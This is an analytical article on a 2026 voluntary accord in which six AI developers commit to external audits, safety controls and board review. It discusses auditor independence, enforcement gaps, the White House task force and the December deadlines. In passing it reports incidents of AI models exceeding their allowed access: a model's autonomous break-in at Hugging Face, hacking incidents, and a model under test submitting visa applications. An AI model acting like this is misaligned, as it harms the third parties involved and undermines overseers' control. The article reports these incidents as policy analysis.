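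The accord also lets a company choose between an "auditor", who knows how to examine the company's controls and the evidence that they work, and an "evaluator", who knows how models behave and how people attack them. Desai thought that both kinds of expertise were necessary. She gave the example of a new joint service from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines an ordinary security audit with quarterly technical tests.

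Independence is harder to arrange than expertise. A firm that helped design a developer's controls would be judging its own work, and a firm that hopes for other contracts has a reason to be lenient. Accounting has had the same problem. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned more from selling Enron other services than from auditing it, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred the auditors of listed companies from selling them many other services. The act also made a committee of each company's independent directors responsible for choosing the auditor.

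The AI companies could easily copy both rules, since the accord already gives them the committee. They could also adopt the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions on what outside testers disclose. The accord includes neither the rules nor the conditions, so a developer's management may hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope and replace the firm after a bad report.

Desai raised the hardest case, in which an evaluator finds a serious weakness and the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the scope. The board committee can only respond to risks that are accurately reported to it.

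### What stays private, and what follows a breach

None of the four commitments requires a company to publish an audit, its scope or the auditor's name. The reports go to the company's directors, so an insurer or a hospital choosing between two chatbots may learn nothing from them. California's SB 53 is stricter about disclosure because it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

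The accord also sets no penalty for breaking a promise. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and expected the companies to be "policing each other" because their businesses were at stake if something went wrong. The companies would need to see each other's audits to do that, but none of the four commitments gives them access.

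Existing law may provide some of the enforcement that the accord lacks. As with the 2023 commitments, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might treat a broken promise as deception, most easily if a company falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor. Trump seems to have had other agencies in mind. Duball noticed that when Trump listed those that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

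Private lawsuits are another possibility. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs argue that the company violated California's computer fraud law and that the model's autonomy is no defence. The break-in came before the accord, but a plaintiff in a later case could quote the company's signed promise to ensure that its models do not hack.

The administration has also set up a group to watch over the companies. On 29 September, Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people, and then named four officials to lead what he called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is the chair, and Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael are the vice-chairs.

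Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). This looks like the kind of access the accord was meant to prevent, although anything the model did before 29 September would not breach it. The four officials warned AI companies that slow notification, weak fixes and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

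It is less clear what they would do about it. The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, as reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). But the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

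Two of the accord's projects could make it firmer. Clayton is running a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael is building a shared reporting system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The reporting system would at least give officials some evidence, other than the companies' own audits, of whether the controls work.

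### The case for the accord

Supporters of the accord mostly defend it as a beginning. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start", and Amodei added that the means of dealing with AI's risks were still under discussion. David Sacks sounded more satisfied, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Johnson explained his preference for voluntary commitments over a law by telling reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI, and that agreement had been "elusive". A one-page text about controls and audits will date more slowly than a law that names particular tests, because it omits the details that would make it easy to enforce.

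Huang said innovation and safety do not conflict, because companies are also inventing ways to make AI safer. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, similarly told Rugaber and colleagues that developers need freedom to improve their safety methods as well as their models. This supports leaving the method unspecified, but it does not justify leaving the auditor's qualifications unspecified or keeping the results private.

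The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) described the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The best thing about the accord is probably its speed. The companies took about a week to go from idea to signature, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, so the realistic alternative in September was no federal commitment. The accord's signatories also include Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code, and xAI, which signed only one chapter of it.

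Critics reply that speed is of little use if companies break their promises under pressure. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that the accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alexander Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, pointed to the summer's hacking incidents and expected the consequences to grow as models improve.

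These criticisms are compatible with signing the accord, since an audit can find a real fault whether or not Congress later acts. But they count against treating the accord as a substitute for law, as Sacks seems to do in his remarks.

The government could also leave the unfinished details to the industry. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could decide who qualifies as an auditor, but the companies would then be choosing the rules for their own auditors.

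### The deadlines set in December

The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six companies, and the White House published a timetable that evening. The first two columns below follow Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The third is an inference from the wording.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What an outsider could check |
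|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, unless the company describes the team's powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether it appeared, and how specific it is |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
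| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet to check whether it is keeping its promises | Whether the company reports a meeting |

The board review is the weakest item. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to hold it. The standards due the same day are firmer, because the signatories "committed" to having them. But it isn't clear whether "minimum internal standards" means one minimum for all six companies or a different one for each, and only a common minimum would be a step toward a shared standard.

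Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, noted several other gaps. The companies must hire an auditor by the end of December, but they have no deadline for finishing an audit or putting the safeguards fully into practice. Nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to cover.

The dates are also in an awkward order. The auditors arrive a month before the standards they will audit against. Directors are supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due, when an auditor could have finished very little work, so at the first review a board committee may have only management's account to rely on.

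The task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Faisal. This is convenient because the Forum already works on testing methods and thresholds. However, its members include Microsoft and Amazon, the two companies that attended the lunch without signing. They may be able to influence how the accord develops without having made any commitments under it.

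By 6 December, when Stan described the pledges as still voluntary, none of the deadlines had arrived.

### What kind of buy-in this is

The accord has so far changed very little about how companies work. It has secured six signatures, a second meeting that all six companies attended, and a set of dates. The dates are useful because the Seoul commitments suggest that more companies act on a specific task with a deadline than on a general promise. They also make it possible to identify a company that does nothing.

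The companies have not yet had to give up much. An audit is a small expense for businesses of this size, and it may help them with customers, investors and the White House. The free-riding problem is therefore mild at this stage, and all six may well hire auditors on time. The problem would become severe if an auditor found a fault that took three months to fix while rivals kept releasing models. The accord lets the company and its directors decide whether to delay a release for the fix.

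Better evidence could appear early in 2027 if a company names an auditor that sells it nothing else, publishes the scope of the audit and describes what the auditor could access. It would be stronger evidence if a company delayed a release because of an auditor's finding.

Developers can make that kind of decision. On 28 September, the day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, although no accord required it to. The halt probably cost the company more than hiring an auditor will.
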